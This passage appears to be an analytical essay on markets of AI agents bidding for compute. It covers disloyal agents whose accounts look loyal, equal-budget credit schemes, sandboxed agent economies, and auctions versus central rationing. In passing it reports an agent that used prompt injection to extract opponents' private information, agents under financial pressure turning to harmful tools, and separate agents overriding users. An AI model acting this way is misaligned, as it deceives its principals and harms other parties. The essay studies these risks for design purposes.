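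The principal has no reason to worry, because the agent's account looks exactly like that of a loyal agent that reinvests for its principal. The principal could protect itself by withdrawing the profits every evening. But principals who do this will have less to bid with than those who let their agents keep the money, so competition pushes them to stop.

Disloyal agents eventually have to spend their money on something unprofitable, and they then start to shrink like any other badly run firm. Defenders of market selection could make this point in reply, but it is not very reassuring if that spending causes the harm people were worried about.

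Some recent evidence suggests that a profitable agent can behave badly even if it has no secret aims. Clubic describes an analysis by Michelle Vaccaro of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT. One of the most effective agents used prompt injection to get its opponents to reveal private information. Anyone who chose an agent based on its results in the competition might have chosen that one.

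EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an Anthropic study of simulated consulting and software work. In one task, a lender could earn more by charging higher rates to borrowers with poor credit. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.8 and 0.35. A market would have rewarded the team. But this was one of twelve tasks, and the newer Opus 4.5 showed smaller gaps in ethics across the consulting tasks.

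Losing money may also change how an agent behaves before it leaves the market. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had agents run small businesses in a simulated economy where bankruptcies were common. Financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose to recover their losses, and the available options were often harmful, such as activities on the dark web. The setting is artificial, but the finding raises a problem for the selection argument, which assumes that failing agents do no harm as they lose money and leave the market.

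### Equal budgets

One response to the danger that an agent with the wrong aims gets rich is to stop wealth from determining how resources are allocated. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as processor time, datasets and priority in a queue.

The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to explain what makes a division of resources fair. A division passes his *envy test* if nobody would prefer someone else's resources and leftover money to their own.

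Equal budgets and common prices are enough to pass this test, as long as everyone chooses well. Suppose two users each have 100 credits, a processor hour costs 60, and a block of memory costs 40. One user buys the hour and keeps 40 credits, and the other buys the memory and keeps 60. Each could have afforded what the other has but chose something else, so neither has reason to envy the other.

When nobody knows which agents to trust, the strongest argument for the proposal is that it limits the damage any one agent can do. If each principal gets 100 credits a week and unspent credits expire, the disloyal agent can't save up 673. An agent that exaggerates and spends 78 credits tonight on an hour that hardly matters has only 22 left for the rest of the week. A rich principal also can't buy priority over a poor one, whereas in an ordinary auction a high bid may reflect a large bank balance more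 than an urgent job.

Equal budgets reduce total welfare, and economists call the welfare lost by choosing a fair allocation over the best one the *price of fairness*. Suppose the operator itself owns the hours that cost 30, 45 and 65, and each of the four buyers receives 100 credits that expire tonight. Since the credits have no other use, all four bid 100, and the operator has to draw lots. Each buyer wins three times out of four, so the average surplus is 0.75 × 310 − 140 = 92.50, or 77 per cent of the maximum. If the credits last all week, agents have a reason to save them for the most important evenings, and the loss should be smaller. But a principal whose work is important every evening still gets no more credits than one whose work never is.

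Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections themselves. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of each hour it wins, so equal credits don't guarantee equal chances. People without agents, or who don't want an agent to act for them, have no say. Societies also disagree about what counts as fair.

A more basic difficulty is that agents choose on their users' behalf. Tomašev and colleagues allow for a version of the envy test in which no agent, rather than no user, prefers another's bundle. If an agent has misunderstood its user, an allocation can pass this version even though the user would prefer someone else's bundle. The two versions could often give different results when agents know as little about their users as those in Project Swap.

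Equal budgets also depend on counting principals correctly. A firm that passes itself off as five customers gets five budgets, so the identity checks that protect an auction from false names matter even more here.

### Keeping the agents' economy separate

Tomašev and colleagues call a set of markets in which agents trade with one another a *sandbox economy*. Someone may have designed it, or it may have emerged without a plan. It may also be more or less *permeable*, depending on how much events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa.

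They expect that without intervention, a large agent economy, closely connected to the human one, will emerge by accident. They worry most about speed, because agents that negotiate thousands of deals a second could cause sudden crashes in many markets at once. Automated trading is thought to have caused a similar collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010. If agents trade in their own currency, and people supervise its exchange for ordinary money, a crash in the agent economy may not spread to the human one. A separate economy would also be a safer place to study how agents behave. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that little is known about how agents behave in complex, realistic settings, and that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to something worse.

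Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to do things for people outside it. They also point out that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is. Keeping it separate would require many companies and governments to act together, even though each might gain by letting its own agents trade freely.

People would also have a strong incentive to get around the barrier. A principal with spare credits and one with money and a deadline can both gain from a private sale. Enough of these sales would turn the credits back into ordinary money and undo the equal budgets.

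Separating credits from dollars offers little protection against misaligned aims. The fraudster in the earlier example needs only a processor hour to send its emails, and they reach their victims whether it paid in dollars or credits. The separation therefore has to come with limits on what a running job can do, such as which networks it can reach.

Someone also has to govern such an economy. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide governing powers among several institutions, as existing markets do. For people harmed by a deal between agents on two platforms, having someone with the authority to put things right might matter more than which auction the agents used.

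### Markets and central rationing

An operator that distrusts the agents could stop taking bids and decide which agents get an hour, but whether this helps depends on what the operator knows.

Suppose again that the operator has the three cheapest hours to give out and four buyers want them. If it draws lots, the average surplus is 92.50. The auction in which one agent wrongly bids 95 still achieves 100 because the other three bids are accurate, so one bad agent is not enough to make a lottery the better choice. If all the bids were unrelated to true values, the auction would do as well as the lottery on average. It would do worse only if the errors tended to favour the least valuable jobs.

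Leaving out the buyer at 50 gives the full 120, while leaving out one of the others gives 83 on average. The operator would therefore match the auction's 100 if it could identify the least valuable job about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. This may be realistic inside a company where the operator knows the projects, but it is much less realistic in a public market.

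Asking the agents how urgent their jobs are wouldn't show the operator which jobs are actually urgent. A misguided agent would give the operator the same wrong answer it gives an auction, and an agent that wants to exaggerate could do so without paying for a higher bid. Rationing improves on an auction only if the operator has information that doesn't come from the agents, such as contracts, records of past jobs or direct contact with the principals.

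The comparison changes if the operator suspects that an agent is doing serious harm. When the principal is the fraudster, its job is truly worth 95 to it, so the auction always gives it an hour. A lottery leaves it out one time in four:

| Harm to the victims | Auction | Lottery, on average | Job refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 85 | 81 | 120 |
| 75 | 70 | 70 | 120 |
| 100 | 45 | 51 | 120 |

The lottery is better once the harm exceeds 75. But refusing the job is far better than using either system, and an operator that can recognise a fraud can refuse it under any system.

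*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on four everyday tasks in which simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Depending on the model and the task, the separate agents stalled, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. When agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly improved the results.

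The study is fairly strong evidence against leaving agents to settle conflicts by talking to each other. It's weaker evidence against auctions, because it compared ways of delegating a shared task and didn't test whether prices could settle the same conflicts. The central agent also served all the users directly, while the cluster's operator has to deal with agents that may misrepresent their users.

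However, Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 traffic-control study by Geffner and others in which achieving the highest total welfare required decentralised competition. A planner that directly controlled most of the vehicles couldn't both keep every participant willing to take part and withstand competition.

Central rationing also concentrates risk in the scheduler. In the auction, an agent that misreads its principal wastes one hour and costs the market 20. If a central scheduler makes systematic mistakes, or someone manipulates it, every hour may go to the wrong job. An operator that distrusts its customers' agents and therefore has an AI model do the scheduling needs to be much surer of that model than of any single bidder.

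The operator can centralise some decisions and not others. It could refuse jobs that it has good reason to think harmful, limit what each verified principal can spend in a week, and auction the hours among the remaining jobs. This uses what the operator knows, and relies on bids for the details of each job, which it would struggle to learn any other way. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions could still win an hour it shouldn't have, but the loss would be small, and its principal would have the means and a reason to correct the agent.
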